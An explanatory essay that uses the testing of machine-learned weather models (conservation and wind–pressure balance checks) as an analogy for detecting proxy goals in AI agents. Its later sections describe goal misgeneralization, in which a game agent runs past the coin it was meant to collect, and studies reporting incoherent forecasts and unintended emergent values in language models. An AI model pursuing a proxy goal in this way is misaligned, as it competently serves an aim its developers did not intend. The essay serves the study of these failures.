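# Testing whether a model learned the mechanism or a shortcut: lessons from machine-learned weather models

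## Mechanisms, shortcuts and proxy goals

A learned weather model is a neural network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the present one, using patterns it picked up from decades of past weather. Older, physics-based models step the equations of fluid motion and heat forward in time. They had improved steadily for some seventy years when learned models began to match their scores around 2022. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based system had long been the leading one, now runs both kinds. Its learned model, the AIFS, went into full operation in February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based system's for most variables, in forecasts out to 15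 days.

Those scores don't show how the network gets its answers. It may have learned how the atmosphere works, in which case it should cope with weather unlike any in its training data. Or it may have learned patterns in the historical record that usually accompany the right answer but will one day stop doing so. Meteorologists have built tests to find out which. Developers of AI agents, systems that act as well as predict, face a similar problem. An agent that did everything right throughout training may be pursuing what its developers want, or it may be pursuing another goal that happened to lead to the same behavior. Weather models are useful for studying this problem because physics provides an independent account of the right answer, and no one has such an account for an agent's goals.

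### How a learned weather model works

Both kinds of model start from a state, which is a long list of numbers giving temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at points on a grid around the globe and at many heights. A physics-based model puts those numbers into equations and solves them in small time steps. Clouds, radiation and small-scale motion are too fine for the grid, so the model approximates them with formulas that specialists tune by hand. Physics-based forecasts need a lot of computing power. According to *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a ten-day forecast on a 0.25° grid takes hours on hundreds of supercomputer nodes.

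A learned model replaces all of this with one function. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the common design as

x(t + Δt) = NN_θ(x(t))

where x(t) is the state at time t, Δt is a fixed step, often 6 to 24 hours, and NN_θ is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ.

During training, the network receives a recorded state and predicts the state one step later. A loss function measures the gap between the prediction and the record, and an optimizer slightly adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to shrink it. This cycle repeats over about 40 years of weather. The loss is usually the mean squared error, the average of (prediction − record)², or the mean absolute error, the average of |prediction − record|. Neither contains any physics, so even when a forecast creates air out of nothing, the loss depends only on how far its numbers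 are from the record.

To forecast more than one step ahead, the model repeatedly takes its own output as the next input. This process is called a rollout, and errors accumulate along it. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei Cloud, keeps the rollout short by using four networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a seven-day forecast needs only seven applications of the 24-hour network. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, always steps six hours, so a ten-day forecast needs forty applications. To limit this accumulation, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022, *GraphCast*) trained the model on the squared error over a single step first, and then over longer and longer rollouts, up to twelve steps, or three days.

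GraphCast also shows how large the problem is. Its grid has 1,038,240 points with 227 numbers at each, so one state holds more than 235 million values, and the network takes two states as input (the present one and the one six hours earlier). The network has only 36.7 million parameters, but it beat ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

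NeuralGCM, from Google Research, is a hybrid of the two kinds. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, kept an equation solver for the large-scale flow but replaced the hand-tuned formulas with a neural network, which supplies the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion in each vertical column of air. They trained the network with the solver running, on rollouts that grew from six hours to five days, so it learned corrections that work together with the equations. Because people wrote part of the physics into NeuralGCM, the doubt about what the network learned mainly concerns the column effects, whereas in GraphCast or Pangu-Weather it concerns the whole model.

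### ERA5, the common source

Nearly all of these models learned from ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, that ECMWF makes by running a physics-based model through history and correcting it with observations. It gives hourly global fields on a 31 km grid from 1940 onwards, according to the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast both trained on data from 1979 to 2017, when satellite observations were plentiful. According to the ECMWF Newsletter, ECMWF used one version of its forecasting system for the whole reconstruction so that upgrades would not show up as changes in the weather.

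A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns from both the atmosphere and a physics-based model, and the physics-based model dominates where observations are sparse. ERA5 also has artifacts. Its near-surface winds jump slightly at 10:00 and 22:00 UTC because the system takes in observations in twelve-hour batches, and its global energy fluxes do not quite balance. A network with hourly steps could lower its loss by reproducing the wind jumps without predicting real winds any better.

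This dependence may weaken. ECMWF is producing a successor, ERA6, and Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect to publish its first years towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*). ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a bigger change, a system that forecasts directly from observations.

### Mechanism and shortcut

A mechanism is the set of dependencies that produce an outcome and still predict it when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data through a correlation that can fail elsewhere. Because a mechanism and a good shortcut give the same answers on the training data, we distinguish them by how well they predict when conditions change.

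*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy problem in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like. At least three rules, based on shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), fit the training pictures equally well. Shape is the right rule only because the people who set the task chose it, and nothing in the training pictures indicates that choice.

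The usual way to test a network is to hold back a random part of the data, train on the rest and score the network on the part held back. This catches a network that merely memorized its examples, but it cannot catch one that learned a shortcut, because the correlation behind the shortcut also holds in the held-back data. Catching a shortcut takes an out-of-distribution test, meaning one whose data differ from the training data in some respect, and the tester needs to specify which. The rearranged pictures were out of distribution in position but not in shape. Geirhos and colleagues add that such a test needs a well-defined right answer. We learn little from how a network labels a picture of white noise, since the picture contains no star or moon.

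In 2026, ECMWF's learned weather model, the AIFS, showed something close to a shortcut. Learned models start their forecasts from an analysis, the best current estimate of the state of the atmosphere, which at ECMWF comes from the physics-based system. ECMWF upgraded that system in 2026, which changed only how the analysis described the atmosphere. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the first version of the AIFS made errors up to 20% larger in near-surface temperature when it started from the new analysis. Further training on samples of that analysis removed the extra error, except for a small amount in the Arctic. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that the upgrade also prompted ECMWF to stop running models from outside developers in real time. ECMWF lists GraphCast among these models.

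The AIFS seems to have learned some peculiarities of one analysis system, though it is hard to say how much of what it learned they make up. Its error grew by a fifth, a much smaller failure than that of the star-and-moon network, which was reduced to guessing. A model can have learned a good deal of real meteorology and still rely on such peculiarities, because "mechanism" and "shortcut" describe individual dependencies, and one network can contain many of both.

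Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains the result. They adapt this rule from animal psychology, where Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1903 that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. In one experiment, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and the apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

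The rule sets a burden of proof that can be met. "Adequately" means that the shortcut has to account for all of the results. As a model passes more tests of different kinds, a sceptic needs a separate shortcut to explain each one, and at some point the mechanism becomes the simpler explanation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether machine-learned weather models have learned atmospheric dynamics or just the way weather tends to unfold, as one might learn a video. They interpret the tests so far as showing that the models have learned aspects of the dynamics. Forecast scores would not have settled the question. In the second version of ECMWF's AIFS, the large overturning circulation of the tropics came out correctly for the first time, with air rising and sinking at realistic speeds, but Clare and colleagues note that this did not translate directly into better scores.

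### Proxy goals

The same thing can happen with a system's goals. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a platform video game where the goal was to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but it ran to the right-hand end without collecting the coin.

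Fetching the coin was the intended goal, the one the developers wanted the system to pursue. Running to the right was a proxy goal, one that coincided with the intended goal in training and that the system may pursue instead. The agent showed goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, relate the idea to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut lies in the goal. They say only that the agent behaves *as if* in pursuit of the proxy, so the definition concerns behaviour and applies whether or not the agent has anything like a desire.

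People tend to overlook competence when they test an agent's goal. Suppose the developers change the scenery and the agent falls into the first pit. This is a failure of competence and reveals nothing about the agent's goal, because the fall would stop it from reaching either the coin or the right-hand end. If the agent instead runs expertly past the coin, that is a failure of goal. This second kind of failure is more worrying in a capable system, because the system applies all its skill to the wrong goal. If a test of goals is too hard for the agent, testers will confuse the two kinds of failure.

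### Why training scores cannot decide

An attempt at a level of the coin game can satisfy only the intended goal, only the proxy, both, or neither.

| | Agent reaches the right-hand end | Agent does not reach the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gets the coin** | Ordinary success in training | Possible only if the coin lies elsewhere: the agent fetches it and stops |
| **Agent does not get the coin** | Possible only if the coin lies elsewhere: the agent runs past it | Ordinary failure in training, such as a fall into a pit |

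While the coin stays at the right-hand end, every attempt lands in the top left or the bottom right, where the two goals agree. Now take two hypotheses, that the agent pursues the coin and that it pursues the right-hand end. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after seeing some scores are

odds after = [P(scores | coin) / P(scores | right-hand end)] × odds before.

Two equally skilled agents, one with each goal, would produce the same scores in those two cells, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. Adding a million more training levels doesn't change them either, nor does raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9%. Only the other two cells provide evidence about the goal, though other kinds of evidence, such as the network's internals, might still help. The table also works for weather if "the forecast is right" replaces the coin and "the shortcut gives the same forecast"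 replaces the right-hand end.

In real training, a few levels will usually have the coin in an odd place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that these few may not teach the agent to pursue the intended goal instead of the proxy. They call a level non-distinguishing if every best way to pursue the proxy is also a best way to pursue the intended goal, so that training there never counts against the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one best way to pursue the proxy loses a definite amount of the intended reward. In their example, a mouse should find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the corner. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and one training maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so it passes if training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the mouse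 is then placed where nine mazes in ten have the cheese elsewhere, and ignoring the cheese can lose more than half the reward, its average shortfall can exceed 0.45.

The theorem establishes that such a mouse can get through training. It gives no probability that training will produce one, and for that one needs to know which solutions networks tend to prefer. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point to a result about Bayesian learning that ought to worry anyone whose proxy is simpler than the goal. Roughly, the solution with the lowest value of

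n·ℓ + λ·log n

wins, where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. A proxy with a slightly higher loss can stay ahead for a long time if it is simple enough. With a difference of 0.001 in ℓ and of 10 in λ, the intended solution overtakes it only after about 117,000 examples. Networks do not in practice learn by exact Bayesian inference, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is a guide to what might happen and no more. "Run right" is at any rate a simpler rule than "find the coin, wherever it is, and go there".

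The remaining options are to fill the empty cells or to find evidence that does not depend on them. For a weather model, that evidence has to concern the relationships the network has in effect learned, such as how wind follows from pressure or what a storm does over warm water. For an AI agent, it has to concern the goal the agent pursues, because an agent may represent where the coin is and still run past it. To test weather models, meteorologists check whether forecasts conserve mass and energy and keep related variables in balance, and they break forecasts down by spatial scale. They also run models from simplified conditions for which theory gives the outcome, withhold whole classes of storm from training, measure how a forecast responds to small changes in its starting point, and look inside the networks for features that correspond to something physical.

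## Conservation and balance checks on weather models

A conservation check adds up a global total in a forecast, such as the mass of the atmosphere, and compares it with what physics requires. A balance check tests whether variables at the same place, such as wind and pressure, are consistent with each other. Both can be run without knowing anything about the network that produced the forecast, and a forecast can pass them even if it gets the weather wrong.

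### Mass, water and energy

The strictest check is on dry air, meaning air without its water vapour. Its total mass should stay constant over ten days, because practically none enters or leaves the atmosphere. The total mass of water in the atmosphere can change a little as the oceans evaporate and rain falls, but over time the gains and losses have to balance. Energy enters the atmosphere as sunlight and leaves as heat radiated to space. Within the atmosphere, it converts between heat, gravitational potential energy, latent heat in water vapour and the kinetic energy of wind.

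Surface pressure is the weight of the air above a square metre, so dividing it by gravity gives the mass of that air. Subtracting the water vapour and summing over the globe gives the dry mass:

M_d = Σ A_i · (p_i / g − W_i)

Here A_i is the area of grid cell i, p_i its surface pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity and W_i the mass of water vapour above each square metre. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, fit a straight line to M_d over the length of a forecast and express its slope m as a percentage of the starting mass:

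drift = 100 × m / M_d(start), in % per day

For example, dry air exerts an average surface pressure of about 98,300 Pa. If the fitted line falls by 3.05 Pa a day, the drift is 100 × (−3.05) / 98,300, or −0.0031% a day. GraphCast drifts at this rate over ten days, losing about 30 Pa in total. That is roughly the pressure difference between the floor and ceiling of a room, and over the whole globe it amounts to about 1.6 trillion tonnes of air.

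Some change in water and energy is natural, so Kasteleyn and colleagues subtracted the trend in ERA5 over the same days. They followed 366 forecasts, one from each day of 2020, for ten days each. Their five models were Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, NeuralGCM, FuXi (a learned model from Fudan University) and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. FuXi is absent from the conservation results because the public archive they used has no humidity data for it.

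| Drift over ten days, % per day | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 |
| Water, relative to ERA5 | −0.1014 | −0.2703 | +0.1849 | +0.0183 |
| Energy, relative to ERA5 | −0.0101 | −0.0175 | −0.0023 | +0.0029 |

Over ten days, Pangu-Weather dries the atmosphere by 2.7% and GraphCast moistens it by 1.8%. Both errors are modest. The atmosphere holds enough vapour to cover the globe with about 25 mm of water, so Pangu-Weather loses about 0.07 mm a day, compared with about 3 mm that falls as rain.

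HRES also fails to conserve water and energy. It loses about 0.10% of its water a day, and its energy drift is more than four times GraphCast's. Kasteleyn and colleagues expected this, since forecasting centres tune such models for accuracy over days and care less about conservation over long periods. But HRES solves the equations of motion, and nobody doubts that it contains the mechanism, so conservation errors of this size can't show that a model lacks it.

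A fitted slope can also miss large errors that come and go. *ACE* (2023) describes a learned climate model whose average dry-air pressure deviated by up to 150 Pa, five times GraphCast's ten-day loss. The deviation had no trend over the years, so a fitted slope would be close to zero.

### Wind, pressure and temperature

Air starts to move from high pressure towards low. Because the Earth rotates, the Coriolis effect turns the moving air aside, until it flows along the lines of equal pressure with the two forces nearly cancelling. The wind at which they would cancel exactly is the geostrophic wind, and its speed is

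V_g = |∇Φ| / f

where Φ is the geopotential (the height of a surface of constant pressure, multiplied by g), ∇Φ is its horizontal slope, and f is the Coriolis parameter, which is zero at the equator and grows towards the poles. Suppose the 500 hPa surface, about 5.5 km up, drops by 60 m over a distance of 600 km in the mid-latitudes, where f is about 0.0001 per second. Then V_g is 9.81 × 60 / 600,000 / 0.0001, or about 10 m/s. If the forecast wind there is 30 m/s, the wind and the pressure field don't fit.

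Hydrostatic balance is the vertical counterpart. The weight of a layer of air nearly cancels the upward push of the pressure beneath it. Warm air is less dense, so a warmer layer between two given pressures has to be thicker:

Φ_500 − Φ_850 = R · T_v · ln(850/500)

R is the gas constant for dry air, and T_v is the layer's average temperature with a small correction for moisture. Each extra degree makes this layer about 15.5 m thicker. A forecast that warms the layer without thickening it violates the relation.

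It would be natural to score a forecast by its distance from perfect balance, with zero as the best result. That would reward the wrong thing. Where the wind departs from geostrophic balance, air speeds up, slows down, converges and rises, and rising air makes cloud and rain. An atmosphere in perfect balance would have hardly any weather. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore measure the typical mismatch in the forecast and in ERA5, as a root-mean-square error (RMSE), and report the difference:

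excess imbalance = RMSE(forecast) − RMSE(ERA5)

A positive value means that the forecast is less balanced than ERA5, a negative one that it is more balanced.

| Excess imbalance | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geostrophic, 12 hours (m/s) | 0.29 | 0.95 | −0.25 | −0.32 | 4.90 |
| Geostrophic, 5 days (m/s) | 0.10 | 1.74 | 0.40 | −0.52 | 16.65 |
| Geostrophic, 10 days (m/s) | 0.17 | 1.76 | 2.08 | −0.50 | 28.79 |
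| Hydrostatic, 10 days (m²/s²) | −1.67 | −12.26 | −19.45 | −11.92 | −33.63 |

FuXi stands out because by day ten its winds differ from those implied by its own pressure field by 29 m/s more than ERA5's do. Kasteleyn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two fields no longer match. However, small-scale errors in the pressure field could produce much of the difference even if the broad pattern of wind still followed the broad pattern of pressure. The geostrophic wind depends on the slope of a pressure surface, so small errors in height can have a large effect. On a grid with points 28 km apart, an error of one metre in height between neighbours creates a false wind of 3.5 m/s. Their finding of excess fine-scale energy in FuXi's winds supports this explanation.

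The hydrostatic values are all negative, and for the learned models they grow in magnitude with lead time. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, which removes natural extremes and leaves an artificially balanced state. The effect is small. GraphCast's value of −19.45 m²/s² corresponds to about 2 m of thickness, or an eighth of a degree. Kasteleyn and colleagues also note that most of ERA5's hydrostatic imbalance comes from interpolation between levels and from the way ERA5 takes in observations. A network that did not reproduce those artifacts would also score below zero, so part of the effect may not be a fault.

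A global average can also hide errors, because a forecast can have the right amount of imbalance in the wrong places. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts with ERA5 point by point, using 25 physical quantities in 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and tropical cyclones. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather differed by at most 10% in each of 15 ordinary error scores for tropical cyclone Meari, but by 9.5 points out of 100 in physical structure. Across the seven systems tested, the rankings by accuracy and by structure were still very similar, with a correlation of 0.89.

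### Pangu-Weather in 2023

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) raised early doubts about balance in learned models. It split Pangu-Weather's winds into geostrophic and ageostrophic parts. Both were weaker than in ERA5 and weakened further with lead time. The ageostrophic part weakened faster, so its ratio to the geostrophic part also fell. Bonavita concluded that the winds and the pressure field were growing inconsistent with each other. ECMWF's physics-based model stayed close to ERA5 throughout. Pangu-Weather's vertical motion, calculated from its horizontal winds, was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts at the same resolution.

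The wind profiles covered only three days in September 2023, which is little evidence for a general claim. However, Kochkov and colleagues found a similar problem in GraphCast, whose error in the geostrophic and ageostrophic winds grew with lead time. NeuralGCM was closer to ERA5, and HRES was slightly closer still. In contrast, *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) examined Storm Ciarán and could not conclude that the learned models balanced wind and pressure any worse than the physics-based ones. That comparison used smoothed fields because the raw fields from several of the learned models contained unphysical noise.

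Bonavita found too little imbalance in Pangu-Weather, and Kasteleyn and colleagues later found slightly too much. The difference probably comes from their methods. Bonavita averaged wind speeds poleward of 20° latitude. Kasteleyn and colleagues squared the mismatches, which gives a few large ones a lot of weight, and included latitudes down to 10°. There the Coriolis parameter is a quarter of its value at 45°, so the same bump in the pressure field creates four times as much false wind. A forecast that is too smooth overall but noisy in places could therefore show too little imbalance by Bonavita's method and too much by the other.

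### Hurricanes and a North Sea storm

Near the centre of a cyclone the air turns so sharply that geostrophic balance no longer describes it, and a third force, the centrifugal force, has to enter. The result is gradient wind balance:

v²/r + f·v = ∂Φ/∂r

where v is the speed of the wind around the centre and r the distance from it. Weng and Gori (2025), in *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones*, applied this relation to storms of 2020 to 2025 in the North Atlantic and the western North Pacific, as forecast by Pangu-Weather and by Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft. The models reproduced the tracks well. Their storms obeyed gradient wind balance less often than ERA5's, though, and the ring of strongest wind tended to lie too far out.

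Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, which describes the same work after its journal publication, reports that the sample included roughly 200 storms, all from outside the models' training periods, and that the worst departures were near the storm centres. This sample is a much firmer basis than the one or two cyclones used in many earlier evaluations. ERA5 also underestimates the peak intensity of real storms, according to the account, so a model that agreed with ERA5 could still be wrong about the hurricane.

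*Does AI Learn Physics?* (Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2026) reports a more favourable result for four learned models, including Pangu-Weather and Aurora. The models produced the warm core of a tropical cyclone and the inflow near its base, with fields that were consistent with each other, although the winds were too weak. The two findings can both hold, because a model can arrange all the parts of a storm correctly while its values fail to satisfy an equation at the storm's centre.

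A learned model's forecasts of Storm Poly, which struck the Netherlands in July 2023, failed one balance check and appeared to do too well on another. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) compared the model, Bris, from Norway's weather service, with a physics-based model on the same 2.5 km grid over northern Europe. Away from the storm's centre, Bris's winds departed from geostrophic balance far more than those of the physics-based model or the analysis. Fine-scale noise caused the excess. On so fine a grid, a spurious one-metre height difference between neighbouring points implies a false geostrophic wind of almost 40 m/s. Averaging the fields over squares of 13 by 13 points, about 32 km across, removed most of the excess.

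For the storm's core, Pasquini and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the geopotential and then tested gradient wind balance. In this test, Bris looked better balanced than the real storm. Its winds mostly stayed within 5 m/s of the balanced value, while those in the physics-based forecast and the analysis departed from it by up to 15 m/s. Those larger departures were a real feature of the storm, because Poly was moving east, which strengthened the wind on its southern side and weakened it on its northern side. Bris showed the same asymmetry too faintly, and its strongest winds were much too weak. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that Bris reproduces the balanced state far better than the imbalances that drive change.

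They also checked mass locally. Where air spreads out horizontally, air from above or below has to replace it, so horizontal and vertical motion must match. The two motions matched in the physics-based model and the analysis. In Bris, they matched roughly across the storm as a whole but not at small scales. A global total doesn't reveal this kind of failure, because a surplus in one place can cancel a shortage in another.

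### Passing without having learned anything

NeuralGCM's dry-air drift is almost zero, but this is the least informative result in the conservation table. The archive did not contain NeuralGCM's surface pressure, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's instead. Surface pressure supplies nearly all of the dry-mass sum, so the result mostly reflects ERA5. When they made the same substitution in HRES, its long-term drift barely changed. This is only weak reassurance, because HRES had almost no drift to begin with, and the test could not show whether the substitution would mask a larger one.

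Even if NeuralGCM passed a hydrostatic balance check using its own pressure, the result would be little evidence of what its network learned, because its equation solver assumes hydrostatic balance from the start. For mass, *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) reports that an earlier version drifted in average surface pressure (strictly, in its logarithm), and so did the solver when it ran without the network. The developers then forced the average to stay constant in long runs. Water is a more informative test of the network, because the network supplies the gains and losses in each column of air. NeuralGCM's small water drift is therefore partly a result of what the network learned.

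Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, added a correction after each step of a version of FuXi, a purely learned model. The correction rescales humidity to restore the dry mass, then rainfall to close the water budget, then temperature to close the energy budget. The forecasts improved, most of all at long lead times and for rain, where the uncorrected model produced too much drizzle. This is a good reason to use the correction, but it makes the totals right whatever the network predicts, so correct totals are not evidence that the network learned to conserve anything. Physics-based models use such corrections too. *The ARP-GEM1 Global Atmosphere Model. Part I* (2024) describes a model that rescales surface pressure to hold its dry mass constant.

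Sha and colleagues point out that the commonly used version of ERA5, the reference for these checks, does not strictly conserve mass or energy, so a network could learn to violate conservation by copying its training data faithfully. When Kasteleyn and colleagues repeated their checks against ECMWF's operational analysis, the ten-day drifts hardly changed, but their result for how temperature falls with height reversed. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM had beaten HRES against ERA5, but HRES did better than both against the operational analysis, which it starts from. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in the GFS, the American physics-based model, whose overall score rose from 26.8 to 30.3 when they compared it with its own analyses.

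Smoothing is harder to guard against because it can make a forecast worse while improving its balance. A motionless atmosphere with level pressure surfaces, for example, satisfies geostrophic balance perfectly. Scoring a forecast's imbalance as the excess over ERA5's exposes smoothing, provided that the tester treats a negative value as a fault. Mahapatra and Raj (2026), in *PhysXAI*, propose the term "physical hallucination" for a forecast that breaks a physical law and meets either of two conditions. The first is that its violation exceeds the 95th percentile of violations in the training data while its error is below the model's median. The second is that its violation exceeds the 99.9th percentile, whatever the error. The first condition is useful because it catches forecasts that would mislead anyone who looked only at accuracy. But both conditions count only violations that are too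 large, so they would miss a forecast with too little imbalance, like Bris's storm core.

### What a pass and a failure show

A program that found the day in the ERA5 record most like today and replayed what happened next would pass almost every check described here without computing any dynamics. Because all its states come from the record, its dry mass would hold nearly steady, its winds would fit its pressure field, and its imbalance would be close to the natural amount. Passing these checks therefore rules out noise, heavy smoothing and large conservation errors, but it does little to distinguish a model that has learned the process by which weather develops from one that has learned what usually comes next. Similarly, an AI agent's choices can be consistent with one another while serving the wrong goal.

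A balance check is informative only when the forecast is wrong, because accurate wind and pressure fit each other automatically. Ten-day forecasts often put storms in the wrong places, but at that range GraphCast's winds differed from their geostrophic values by only 2 m/s more than ERA5's winds did. GraphCast's loss function scored wind and geopotential separately, not how well they matched. If both are wrong and still agree, the network has probably learned some dependency between them, though replaying the weather of the wrong day would also produce agreement. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that for Pangu-Weather the size of a day's forecast error explained at most 7% of the variation in any conservation or balance measure, so the checks measure something that accuracy scores miss.

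A failed check shows that a certain relation breaks down in the model's output at a certain scale and lead time, so the forecast is unreliable there for anyone who needs that relation. It does not show that the network never learned the relation. Bris failed on its raw fields but came close to passing once Pasquini and colleagues had averaged out the noise, which suggests that it had learned the balance at scales above about 30 km but did not maintain it at smaller scales. Running the same test on FuXi's ten-day forecasts would help to show whether its winds are really out of balance with its pressure field or whether noise hides the balance between them.

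## Consistency checks on what an AI system values

A conservation check works on a forecast even when nobody knows what the weather will do. A similar check for goals needs a property that must hold for an AI system's choices even when nobody knows which goal it pursues. Two candidates are coherence and invariance. Coherence requires that the system's preferences not be circular, that the value it places on a gamble follow from the value it places on the prizes, and that its probabilities be consistent with each other. Invariance requires that a system pursuing the intended goal not change its action when only a proxy for that goal changes.

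### Forecasts that contradict each other

Coherence is easiest to check in forecasts of events. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, although the check doesn't show which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied rules of this kind to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI language models (networks trained to predict text). The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-3.5-turbo missed by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of pairs and GPT-4 in 10.9%. GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo on Bayes' rule, which links the conditional probabilities of two events, with large violations in 58.8% of cases against 68.6%.

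*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts violations of different rules on one scale by calculating the profit that a trader could make from each. For example, a model might give an event a 0.5 probability of happening and a 0.6 probability of not happening. If these probabilities are treated as prices, a trader can sell the model a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, gaining 10 cents whatever happens.

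Paleka and colleagues use a market in which prices move as the trader bets, which makes the profit smaller. Moving the price of a true statement from a to b earns ln(b/a) dollars, and moving the price of a false one earns ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)). The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1, and earns

if the event happens: ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4)

if it does not: ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6)

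The largest guaranteed profit is about $0.01, at p ≈ 0.45, where the two amounts are equal. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least this large. If the model had answered 0.5 and 0.51, the profit would have been about a hundredth as large.

By this standard o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed the opposite-event check on 58% of pairs built from questions on forecasting websites. Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to forecast better, but the link varied with the rule and the set of questions. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between contradiction and forecast error was 0.92 on the website questions. For opposite events it was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions made from news articles. A model can pass the opposite-event check perfectly by answering 50% to everything. Replacing a model's forecasts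 with the trader's coherent ones, such as 0.45 for 0.5 in the example, made the model more consistent on the targeted check, but did not reliably make it more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

Later work has found the same gap in stronger systems. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests all the logical links in a set of forecasts together (a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however events turn out). It reports that models differ more in coherence than in accuracy, and that forecasts with many logical links are less coherent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) report that systems that compete with expert human forecasters still break the rules of probability, and that simply forcing their forecasts to agree can make them less accurate. They improved both consistency and accuracy by training a second model to reconcile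 related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them.

### Utilities fitted to choices

Goals involve preferences, whereas forecasts express beliefs. Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent that instead prefers C to A would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with what it had at the start and less money. If an agent's preferences are transitive and cover every pair of outcomes, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

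Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such numbers in 23 language models. They drew up 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made the models choose between pairs of them, with each pair in both orders. They then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

Pr(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, for example, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time.

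The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples of outcomes formed a circle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce circles in 25%. Larger models also came closer to the expected-utility rule, under which a gamble's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 2, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

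Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, including some that nobody intended. They calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they only asked the models to choose which of two states of the world they would prefer, and the answers had no consequences.

### Whether the preferences hold up

Forced choices can make weak preferences look definite. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model may answer that it is indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compares the values that models state with the choices they make in scenarios. The two agreed better when models could abstain while stating their values. When models could also abstain in the scenarios, they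 stayed neutral so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.
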